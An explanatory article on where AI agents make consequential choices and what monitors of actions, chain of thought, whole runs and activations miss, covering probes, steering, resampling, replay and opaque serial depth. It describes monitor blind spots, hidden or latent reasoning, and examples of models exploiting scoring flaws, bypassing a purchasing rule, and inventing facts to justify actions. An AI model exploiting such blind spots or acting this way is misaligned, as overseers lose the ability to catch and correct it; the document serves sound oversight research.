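# Where AI agents make their consequential choices, and what monitors of actions and reasoning miss

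## How an agent run works and which parts of it a monitor reads

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads text, writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search or an ordering form, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and businesses have begun to use them for other work.

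An agent can take dozens of actions before a person looks at any of them, so developers and customers use monitors, which are people, programs or models that inspect an agent and flag conduct that needs attention. Monitors usually read the actions in the log, and sometimes also the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts. The consequential choice, the point that most changes the probability of an outcome someone cares about, may not appear in either. It may come many actions earlier, or in computation that leaves no text.

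### The loop, the harness and the log

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's input, executes the tool calls the model outputs, and keeps the log. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the model's context, which is the text it receives as input when producing its next output. The context contains, in order, general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory, and the user's message.

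The model then produces either a final message or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the context and queries the model again. The context grows with every cycle, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in, the harness in Codex replaces the history with something shorter when a run passes a set length, a procedure called compaction.

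A step is one cycle of reasoning, action and observed result. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is everything the agent does on a task from start to finish. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe a recorded step as containing the model's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and the result from the environment. They note that an agent often takes more than 40 steps to resolve an issue in a software project.

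Real logs can be much less complete than that. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft of a common format for such logs, requires the names of the operation and the model's provider, recommends token counts, and makes the text of messages optional. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has detailed tracing off by default. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, an operator who turns it on must also enable the recording of user prompts, tool input details and tool result content. Even then, Claude Code stores no output for a tool call that ended in an error. The events that Anthropic's office agent Cowork exports also contain only metadata by default. An investigator can therefore read the whole run only if someone chose to record it.

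### An invented purchasing run

Suppose an office manager asks a purchasing agent to buy 20 desk chairs for under £4,000 and to compare at least two suppliers before ordering.

- **Steps 1 and 2.** The agent checks the budget, then fetches the list of approved suppliers, which has three names on it.
- **Step 3.** It searches the catalogue of one supplier, Northgate, and receives four chairs with prices.
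- **Step 4.** It writes a plan: order 20 of Northgate's £180 chair, after checking stock and delivery.
- **Steps 5 to 8.** It checks the stock, the delivery date, the address and the account to charge.
- **Between steps 8 and 9.** The context has grown long, so the harness replaces the history with a summary: 20 chairs, budget £4,000, Northgate chair selected, stock and delivery confirmed, order next. The instruction to compare suppliers is missing from it.
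- **Step 9.** The model writes that the chair fits the budget and will arrive in time, and calls the ordering tool. The log gains an entry for a purchase of £3,600.
- **Step 10.** The agent tells the manager that the chairs are on their way.

The agent broke the manager's rule, but the purchase entry doesn't show when that became likely. The entry would be the same whether the model settled on Northgate as soon as it read the list of suppliers, the catalogue results made one chair look so suitable that the search stopped there, or the plan at step 4 left open a second search until the summary removed the reason for one.

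### Tokens, layers and activations

Some of these possibilities leave no trace in any text because of how the model works internally. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text that the software represents as integers. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a long list of numbers for that token, called its activations. The computation for one token can draw on the tokens before it, so information moves up through the layers and forward along the text.

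Information can move from a late layer back to an early one only when the model writes a token, which then enters the stack again at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that in models built on the Transformer, the standard architecture, any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning has to pass through the written text at some point, because the text is the model's working memory. A short chain does not have to. For example, choosing the first supplier on a list may need so little computation that the model completes it in its activations before writing a word about suppliers. Researchers look for such choices with probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from the activations.

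Korbak and colleagues conclude from the argument only that some of the reasoning for a hard task must appear in the text. They leave open whether that includes the part a monitor needs.

### What each kind of monitor reads

Claude Code contains a monitor that reads the agent's actions but not its prose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* documents it in detail, and it now runs by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether to block each call before it runs. The harness removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because attackers plant instructions there. When Anthropic put the prose and tool results back, the monitor became worse at catching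 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When the monitor saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

File reads and text searches never reach this monitor, so it would miss step 3 if Northgate's catalogue were a file on the agent's own machine. If the catalogue were an outside service, the monitor would examine the call and find a harmless search. At step 9 it would receive the order with a product number in it, but could not tell whether the number came from the catalogue or the model made it up. It might still catch the broken rule if the harness kept passing it the manager's original message after the summary replaced the history.

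**Actions and chain of thought.** Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. In the purchasing run, this monitor also reads the plan at step 4 and the sentence before the order at step 9. *CoT Monitoring* reported that, in an early test on coding tasks, GPT-4o could catch a stronger model, o3-mini, exploiting flaws in how the tasks were scored. It also reported that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

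A monitor can also read **the whole run** and compare steps that lie far apart, as it must to connect the single search at step 3 with the manager's rule. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitors on this by asking them to identify the consequential decisions in a coding agent's run and point to the evidence a user would need to check them. Such a monitor doesn't have to wait for the run to end. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) computes 31 simple measures from the log so far, including repeated actions, loops and execution errors. It also queries the agent several times from the same context and compares the actions it proposes, which gives information that no log contains. If the purchasing agent proposed the Northgate order in nine of ten queries at step 5, the choice was nearly settled by then.

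The monitor in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at three moments: after the agent takes in content from an untrusted source, before it selects a tool, and before the tool executes. In the purchasing run, these would be after the catalogue results arrive, before the agent chooses the ordering tool, and before that tool runs. Running this monitor requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means using an open model or hosting the model oneself, so a company that rents a closed model cannot build one.

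The table sets the four kinds against the purchasing run. It assumes that the log keeps the full text.

| Part of the run | Actions only | Actions and chain of thought | Whole run | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Yes | Yes | Yes | As numbers, while the model reads it |
| Search of one catalogue (step 3) | Yes, unless searches skip the check | Yes | Yes | As numbers, while the model writes the call |
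| Catalogue results (step 3) | No | In some designs | Yes | As numbers, while the model reads them |
| Written plan (step 4) | No | Yes | Yes | As numbers, while the model writes it |
| Summary of the history (after step 8) | No | In some designs | Yes | As numbers, while the model reads it |
| Purchase (step 9) | Yes | Yes | Yes | As numbers, while the model writes the call |
| A leaning towards Northgate that the model never wrote down | No | No | No | Possibly |

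### When an outside observer gets only a summary of the reasoning

The second and third columns of the table describe what a model's developer can arrange, but customers often get less. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning and that callers must request a summary if they want one. For each piece of reasoning, the Codex harness receives a short summary and a block of encrypted text, which it passes back to OpenAI's servers at the next step. The item that Codex gets from compaction is also encrypted, so the person running the agent may be unable to read even the text that replaced the history.

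Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Thinking*, gives a similar account. No setting returns the raw chain of thought, only a summary written by a different model, and the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default. Some of these models also write progress notes between tool calls for a person watching. When a customer turns summaries on, the notes and the summarised reasoning arrive in the same form, so the customer cannot tell them apart. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed the providers in May 2026, still listed a full-text option at Anthropic that the current guide rules out. It also found that Google displayed the reasoning in its own console but gave programs an encrypted version.

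The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, gives a safety argument for this secrecy. It declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning because public scrutiny would push developers to train models to write presentable thoughts, which would be less useful to a monitor. But the secrecy leaves outside observers with less information. If the purchasing model had written at step 4 that checking the other two suppliers was too much trouble, the company that runs the agent would learn of it only if the summarising model included the remark.

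### How much was still undecided at the purchase

Very little may still be undecided when the purchase enters the log. *Adversarial Speculative Reasoning Improves Long Horizon Agents* (2026) starts from the observation that most of an agent's reasoning is routine, but a few passages commit it to something, such as one reading of an ambiguous requirement. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that even within the reasoning for one action, the model's preferred action stops changing about halfway through in the median case. Researchers call this the commitment point.

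The answer matters first for stopping an action. A check at step 9 can still prevent the payment, even if the model settled on Northgate much earlier. But the model then continues from the same context. In Claude Code, a blocked agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way, and a person takes over only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If the two-supplier rule is no longer in its context, the purchasing agent may well try Northgate again by another route, unless the refusal restates the rule. A warning at step 4 would leave time to put the rule back into the context. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* measures this margin as the number of steps between the first flag and the unsafe action, which here would be five.

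Knowing when the choice was settled also helps to find the cause of a failure. Huo and colleagues describe failures in which an early flawed step compounds through later ones and becomes visible only at the end of the run, and they ask when the failure became inevitable. In the chair example, the answer determines what needs fixing. If the agent was already certain to choose Northgate from step 3, the operator should look at the instructions or the search tool. If it was going to search a second catalogue and didn't because the summary dropped the rule, the instructions and search tool are fine and the fault is in how the harness summarises.

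Judging intent is harder because the same action can have different origins. Anthropic lists four for a dangerous action: an agent that is overeager to help, an honest mistake, an instruction that an attacker planted in something the agent read, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The difference doesn't matter to a monitor that only has to block the action, but it matters to someone deciding whether to keep trusting the agent. If the model had the manager's rule in its context at step 4 and planned a way around it, that counts against the model. By step 9 the rule was no longer in its context, and a model that had never favoured Northgate might have placed the same order in good faith. Finding a planted instruction in the catalogue would not settle the question either, since the model may have read it and ignored it.

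## How researchers measure when a choice is settled

To say that the purchasing agent had already chosen Northgate at step 4 could mean three things. One is that the choice was readable, meaning that someone could have predicted the order by examining the model's activations or by stopping the model and asking it. Another is that the choice was stable, meaning that the model's preferred action stayed the same from then on. The third is that step 4 caused the order, so a different plan would have led to a different purchase.

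A model can give an answer at one step without having settled on it. It might answer "Northgate" when asked at step 4, switch at step 6 and switch back at step 8. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore scores arithmetic answers on both whether the model is correct when asked at a given point and whether it stays correct at every later point tested. The step where someone observes a stable choice may also have played no part in producing it. If the agent always favours the first name on a list, its preference is stable at step 4, but the plan did not produce it.

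### The shift at each step

The causal claim is easiest to state in probabilities. The shift at step t is the amount by which that step changed the chance of the outcome:

shift at step t = P(outcome | history to t) − P(outcome | history to t−1)

In this hypothetical example, the outcome is that the agent orders from Northgate without checking a second supplier. The agent finishes the task thousands of times from each point in the run. The numbers in the table are invented.

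| History up to and including | Chance of an unchecked Northgate order | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | 0.40 | |
| Budget and supplier list (steps 1 and 2) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Catalogue search and its results (step 3) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Written plan (step 4) | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Further checks and the summary (steps 5 to 8 and after) | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Purchase (step 9) | 1.00 | 0.09 |

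The chance rises by 0.60 over the run. The search contributes 0.46 of that and the logged purchase 0.09. In this version of the run, losing the two-supplier rule from the summary has little effect because the order is already close to certain.

The commitment point, where the model's preferred action stops changing, can fall on, before or after the largest shift. If the only options are "unchecked Northgate order" and "anything else", then "anything else" leads until step 3, and the commitment point falls on the largest shift. If the other 0.60 at the start is instead split into 0.35 for comparing suppliers first and 0.25 for an unchecked order elsewhere, the unchecked Northgate order leads from the start with 0.40. If it still leads after step 2, the commitment point moves back to the manager's request, while the largest shift stays at step 3. The commitment point comes after the largest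 shift if, for example, an action rises from 0.05 to 0.45 but still trails another, then overtakes it with a further rise of 0.10.

Papers use the word "commitment" for several of these quantities. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses it for the stable preference. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use it for the sentence that produces the largest rise in the model's confidence. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, mark every sentence that shifts the chance of deception by more than 0.3 in either direction, so a passage of reasoning can contain several such points or none. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, takes the latest step at which redrawing the agent's decision still measurably changes the outcome. For the chairs, that would be step 9 with a few hundred repetitions, which is enough to tell 0.91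 from 1.00, but it might well be step 3 with only twenty. Two papers that place commitment at different points may therefore not disagree.

### Forced answers

To follow a model's preference through its reasoning, researchers take a finished chain of thought, keep the text up to some point and delete the rest. They add words that demand an answer at once, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model gives. Then they repeat this at later points. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) cuts the text every 30 tokens, samples five short answers at each cut, and computes

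c(t) = share of forced answers at token t that match the final answer

*The belief-action gap* measures the model's probabilities for all four possible moves in a grid world, at up to 80 points per decision, instead of sampling answers.

The curve shows which answer the model would give if it had to answer at each point, but not whether the rest of the reasoning served a purpose. A model that gives the same answer from the halfway point onwards may have spent the second half checking it, and might have changed its answer if the check had failed. Scalena and colleagues dropped every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, so their boundaries describe only problems on which reasoning made a large difference.

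When researchers cut off a model's reasoning and demand an answer, some models keep calculating instead. An answer reached this way would be wrongly counted as one the model had before the cut, so *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* excludes these continuations.

Cutting a model's reasoning short can itself disturb the model, so a changed decision doesn't by itself show that the missing reasoning mattered. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Disrupting the format had pushed the model towards how it behaves without reasoning, when it speaks up almost every time. The real first half of the reasoning pulled decisions back towards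 the original ones, so the content had a modest effect.

Forcing an agent to answer may also create a preference it didn't have. The purchasing agent would name a supplier even if someone demanded one before it had seen the list. In *The belief-action gap*, gpt-oss-20b had a default of moving right. Before it wrote any reasoning, it gave moving right an average probability of 0.66 in the cases where it later moved right, but gave moving up only 0.14 in the cases where it later moved up. An early answer of "right" therefore partly reflects this default.

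*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports the same problem with a tool that answers questions about a model's activations. When the researchers gave it activations from unrelated prompts about philosophy, recipes and code, it chose "drive" over "walk" in 19 of 23 usable cases. An answer of "drive" on the question they were studying was therefore weak evidence, and "walk" was more informative. Measuring the default answer on irrelevant or empty input takes little work, and an early forced answer is hard to interpret without that measurement.

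### Probes

A probe needs no forced answer. Researchers run the model on many tasks, save its activations at a fixed point, such as just before it starts reasoning, and label each case with what the model went on to do. The usual probe gives every activation a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a probability:

P(the model calls a tool) = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights on some cases and test the probe on others. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a separate probe at each of nine positions in the text, for each layer they sampled. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect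 probe scores 1.

A high probe score shows that the activations contain information that predicts the choice, but that information may describe the situation rather than the choice itself. If urgent requests usually end in Northgate orders, a probe can succeed by detecting urgency. Mendi and Bent's probe reached an AUROC of 0.664 before Qwen3-8B had reasoned, but a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the probe added little to what the text alone could predict. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* describes a related confusion between an agent that has encountered a planted instruction and one that will follow it. Probes placed after the reasoning, by contrast, may just recover what the model has written.

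A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations into thousands of features. Some features weighed heavily in the probe and also strongly affected the model's answer. Removing these flipped up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for features picked at random. The researchers could not distinguish the two groups by the probe's weights alone, so they had to intervene on the model.

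### Steering

Steering intervenes on the activations directly. The common version starts from two averages: μ₊, the mean activations in cases where the model called a tool, and μ₋, the mean where it did not. The difference between them gives a direction, which the researchers add to the activations h while the model runs:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the tool-calling vector, and a negative value pushes the model away from calling a tool. The flip rate is the share of cases in which this changes the model's action. Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It flipped no decisions, so the tool-calling vector's effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

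Flips show that pushing along this direction can change the model's tool calls, but they are weaker evidence of how the model decides without a push. Esakkiraja and colleagues used α between 4 and 12 in most of their tests, which means they added several times the average gap between the two groups. They also applied the vector while the model read the prompt and throughout its writing, although they had computed it from the moment before reasoning began. The flips therefore don't show that the model makes its choice at that moment.

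A failure to steer is even harder to interpret. In *The belief-action gap*, activations near the end of the reasoning predicted how decided the model was, but steering them along a single direction produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations over the last twelve tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases, so those activations contained something that influenced the move and that the single direction did not capture.

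### Resampling

Researchers estimate the probabilities in the shift formula by resampling. They keep the text up to a given sentence, have the model continue it many times and count how often the outcome occurs, then repeat this from one sentence later. Merrill and Srivastava drew 50 continuations from each point, which gives the difference between two estimates a standard error of at most about 0.10. Their threshold of 0.3 is therefore roughly three standard errors, and the shift of 0.46 at step 3 would exceed it. Distinguishing 0.40 from 0.42 with the same confidence would take about 11,000 continuations from each point.

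An important sentence can have a small shift. The plan at step 4, for example, has a shift of only 0.02. Suppose that 97.5% of continuations from step 3 contain the same plan, and that when the agent writes a different plan, only 10% end in an unchecked order. The chance of an unchecked order before the plan is then 0.975 × 0.90 + 0.025 × 0.10 = 0.88, as in the table. A different plan would cut that chance from 0.90 to 0.10, but the shift is small because the agent was almost certain to write this one.

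Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use an importance score that picks up such cases. They remove a sentence S, let the model continue 100 times from that place, and keep only the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from S. They then compare outcomes:

importance(S) = D(outcomes with a different sentence ‖ outcomes with S)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)], summed over the possible outcomes a. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. For the plan at step 4, D is about 1.76 with natural logarithms. The score works for any number of outcomes but has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the sentence made the unwanted outcome more or less likely. For yes-or-no decisions, Macar and colleagues use a signed difference, which has the same form as the shift. Models sometimes restate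 a removed idea a few sentences later, and Macar and colleagues use another score to measure how persistently a model does this.

Writing a replacement sentence by hand is easier, but it may be one the model would never write. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into reasoning about blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had little effect on the outcome. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects.

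*The belief-action gap* found that typed text can also have a very strong effect. A sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct switched the forced answer in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how confident the model had been. The results probably differ because Macar and colleagues let the model keep reasoning, so it could ignore or overrule the typed sentence, whereas the grid-world model had to answer at once. Tests that use typed text can therefore underestimate or overestimate the influence of reasoning.

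### Replay

Replay also restores what an agent's actions change outside its text, such as files, stock levels and orders. *ReplayRCA* (2026) returns the environment to its state before a chosen step, carries out a different action, adds the result to the context and lets the same agent continue to the end. It then repeats the procedure with the agent's original action as a placebo, to measure how often the agent would have recovered by chance or because of the restart, and subtracts that rate when computing the score.

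Shah lists five possible changes: redraw the agent's action, dictate an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. Each would test something different about the purchasing agent. The 0.46 at step 3 combines the agent's decision to open Northgate's catalogue with what the catalogue contained. Keeping the search but replacing its results would separate the two. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) makes this kind of change by deleting one of the ten documents a search returned. It reuses the logged steps, so everything before the deletion is identical. To test the summary, a researcher would put the two-supplier rule back into it and continue the run from step 9.

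Replay gives the most direct evidence of what caused an outcome, but the measured effect of a single step can mislead. Resampling an early step also resamples every decision after it. As Shah points out, this can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter, because the decisive later step may come out differently. Shah therefore looks for the latest step with an effect.

Measuring steps one at a time also double-counts effects when two steps cause a failure only together. Suppose the agent breaks the rule only if the search is narrow and the summary drops the rule. Undoing either one prevents the failure, so each is assigned the full effect, and the two add up to twice the total. Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. It would assign half the effect to the search and half to the summary.

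A replayed run can also drift from the original quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the two runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases, and they were often on different pages. Researchers can still compare how such runs end, but they cannot match activations between the runs at later steps.

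The comparison also assumes that a restored agent behaves like the original when nothing has changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that some replay methods have no reported measurement of this. Shah's method does not cover tools with real side effects, so the purchasing agent would have to place its orders in a simulated shop.

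## Choices that can be read before any reasoning is written

Within a step, a model can settle a choice as early as when it is processing its context, before it has written anything. Which choices it can settle then depends on how much it can work out without writing.

### How much a model can compute before it writes

A model produces each token by sending the text through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. It can do many calculations in parallel in a single pass, but when each step depends on the one before and there are too many steps for the layers, the model has to continue the calculation through written tokens.

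Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this limit into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. For a standard Transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

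depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token at each layer, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the sums inside each layer, because a computer can add n numbers in about log₂ n rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 activations per token and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the context adds only 60, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open reasoning model exceeds a depth of 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

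This depth does not accumulate over an agent's run. Written tokens, including written summaries of the history, count as readable steps, so a run of 40 steps has the same opaque depth as one forward pass at full context length. A standard model cannot extend one long unwritten chain of reasoning across steps, although it can reach the same short conclusion again at each step. But the measure counts text as readable even if later training has made it garbled, so a low depth does not guarantee that a person can follow what the model writes.

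Korbak and colleagues write that a model might reason in text either because it cannot do the task otherwise or because it tends to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to. For a choice as simple as picking Northgate, a monitor would depend on that tendency. Korbak and colleagues warn that a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety in such cases.

Rhyming verse is a simple example of a model choosing words before it writes them. The earlier words in a line have to lead to the rhyme at the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite 2025 work by Anthropic's researchers, who found that Claude plans its rhyme words before it completes the line. They also cite a 2023 study in which a single internal state held enough information to predict several later tokens. Both findings concern plans that reach only a few words ahead, far short of a whole run.

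### What models can do without a chain of thought

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured how hard a task can be before a model needs written reasoning. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting the models reason in text before answering. They rated each question by how long a person takes to solve it with pencil, paper and a calculator, using estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 where they had no human data. A model's time horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds half the time.

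GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. Choosing a chair supplier is a decision of the last kind. They think three minutes is probably too short for complex long-term reasoning, such as deciding to collude with other copies of the model.

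GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do much more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reran 37 of the benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. Because so few tasks were too hard for Astra, the short-answer benchmarks gave an estimated horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

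*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes, and notes that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone. One reader objected that the upper limit comes from the imaginary failures, and that Astra might well solve half of any new tasks lasting two to four hours. The lower end is firmer, and even 8 minutes exceeds the 7 minutes that Ward and colleagues projected for 2028.

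A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. These are some of the scores without a chain of thought:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Scheming questions with open-ended answers | 36% | 85% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Subramani tested the limit with questions that chain facts together. One leads from a flag to a country, to its national drink, to the grain in that drink, and finally to a physicist whose first name begins with the same letters. Astra answered it correctly in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one. On a longer chain that began with Einstein's birthplace, Astra was right 20% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 62% when the question named the city, 70% when it named the river, and 100% when it named the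 capital downstream. The API reported no reasoning tokens in any of these tests. Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer the harder questions in under two minutes, so a horizon of 30 minutes does not mean that Astra can do everything a person can do in that time.

A model can also gain from text that contains no reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats…*, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of competition problems right when it had to answer immediately and 51% when filler came before the answer. The filler could be a row of counting numbers, in which case a monitor reading it would see only numbers. Astra gained about 12 percentage points on competition mathematics from 500 filler tokens. In a standard Transformer, filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but does not lengthen the longest chain of dependent operations.

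### Models that reason in vectors instead of text

The limit on serial computation depends on the standard design, and developers have started to change that design. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. It can repeat the block more times for harder problems and needs no special training data. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's internal vector back into the first layer in place of a word. In both designs the model continues reasoning without writing anything.

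Opaque depth then grows with each repetition. If the 60-layer model above took 100 reasoning steps in the style of COCONUT, its depth would be about 492,000, or 29 times that of the deepest open reasoning model. Writing ordinary text alongside the vectors would not reduce the depth, because the long path through the vectors would remain.

How much a model's opaque depth increases can depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a block of text over many passes instead of writing it token by token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if nobody can interpret the information carried from one pass to the next, but only 1.1 times if people can.

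Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reported that part of Astra, a widely used model, passes tokens through the same block of layers more than once. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the method further. In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

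A doubling is small compared with what COCONUT could add, but Sheffield and colleagues equate it with years of growth under the standard design. Raschka points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also need fewer written steps. Subramani suspects that depth does not capture the whole effect. A looped model gets several chances to retrieve a memorised fact, and it passes much more information from one loop to the next than a single written token could hold.

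OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible cause, while Pachocki attributes the broader decline to reasons that do not depend on architecture. OpenAI has not published enough about the design for outsiders to determine the cause.

### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning begins

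These measurements show what a model could decide without writing. Esakkiraja and colleagues looked for choices that two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, appear to make early. They used two benchmarks that give a model a request and a set of tools. In When2Call, the right response is to call a tool in about 57% of examples. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it cannot help. The second benchmark, which draws on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can fulfil with requests that match none of the tools.

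Just before the model wrote its first reasoning token, the best probes predicted whether it would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Predictions were worse at about 5% of the way through the reasoning, but nearly perfect by the end.

The probe's prediction before the reasoning agreed with its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases, and the later prediction almost always matched what the model did. Some of the disagreements must be errors by the probe, and in others the model may have changed course while it reasoned. Agreement was lower in gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers examined separately.

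The dip may occur because the model reconsiders its choice as it reasons, or because the choice is harder to read while the model is restating the request. The lower score shows only that the researchers could read the choice less well at that point.

They then steered the models towards or away from tool calls, using the difference vector described earlier. These are the shares of cases that flipped at the strongest setting, with 100 test cases behind each figure:

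| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The unrelated control vector flipped 0% of cases throughout, but even the strongest push towards or away from a tool call flipped only 45% of the 800 cases in the table.

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. On When2Call, the same steering prevented 18% of tool calls and induced 29% with reasoning off, compared with 49% and 62% with reasoning on. This difference would have no obvious cause if the reasoning only reported a choice the model had already made. The steering vector also acted while the model was writing, so it probably altered the reasoning, which then helped change the action.

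One user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. The probe estimated a 0.16 chance of a tool call, and without steering the model explained that it could not play music. When the researchers steered it towards a tool call, it again noted that the tool only changed the volume, but then reasoned that the user might mean this tool after all and set the volume to 100. The researchers also steered the model away from a tool call when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The model had all the information the search tool needed, but it reasoned that the tool might also require the state and asked the user for more details.

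Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the steered and unsteered responses to see how common such justifications were. Both judges chose the same category for 161 of the induced tool calls. In 108 of these, the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call, and in another 48 it had acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. When steering prevented a call, the model more often hesitated longer or visibly wavered.

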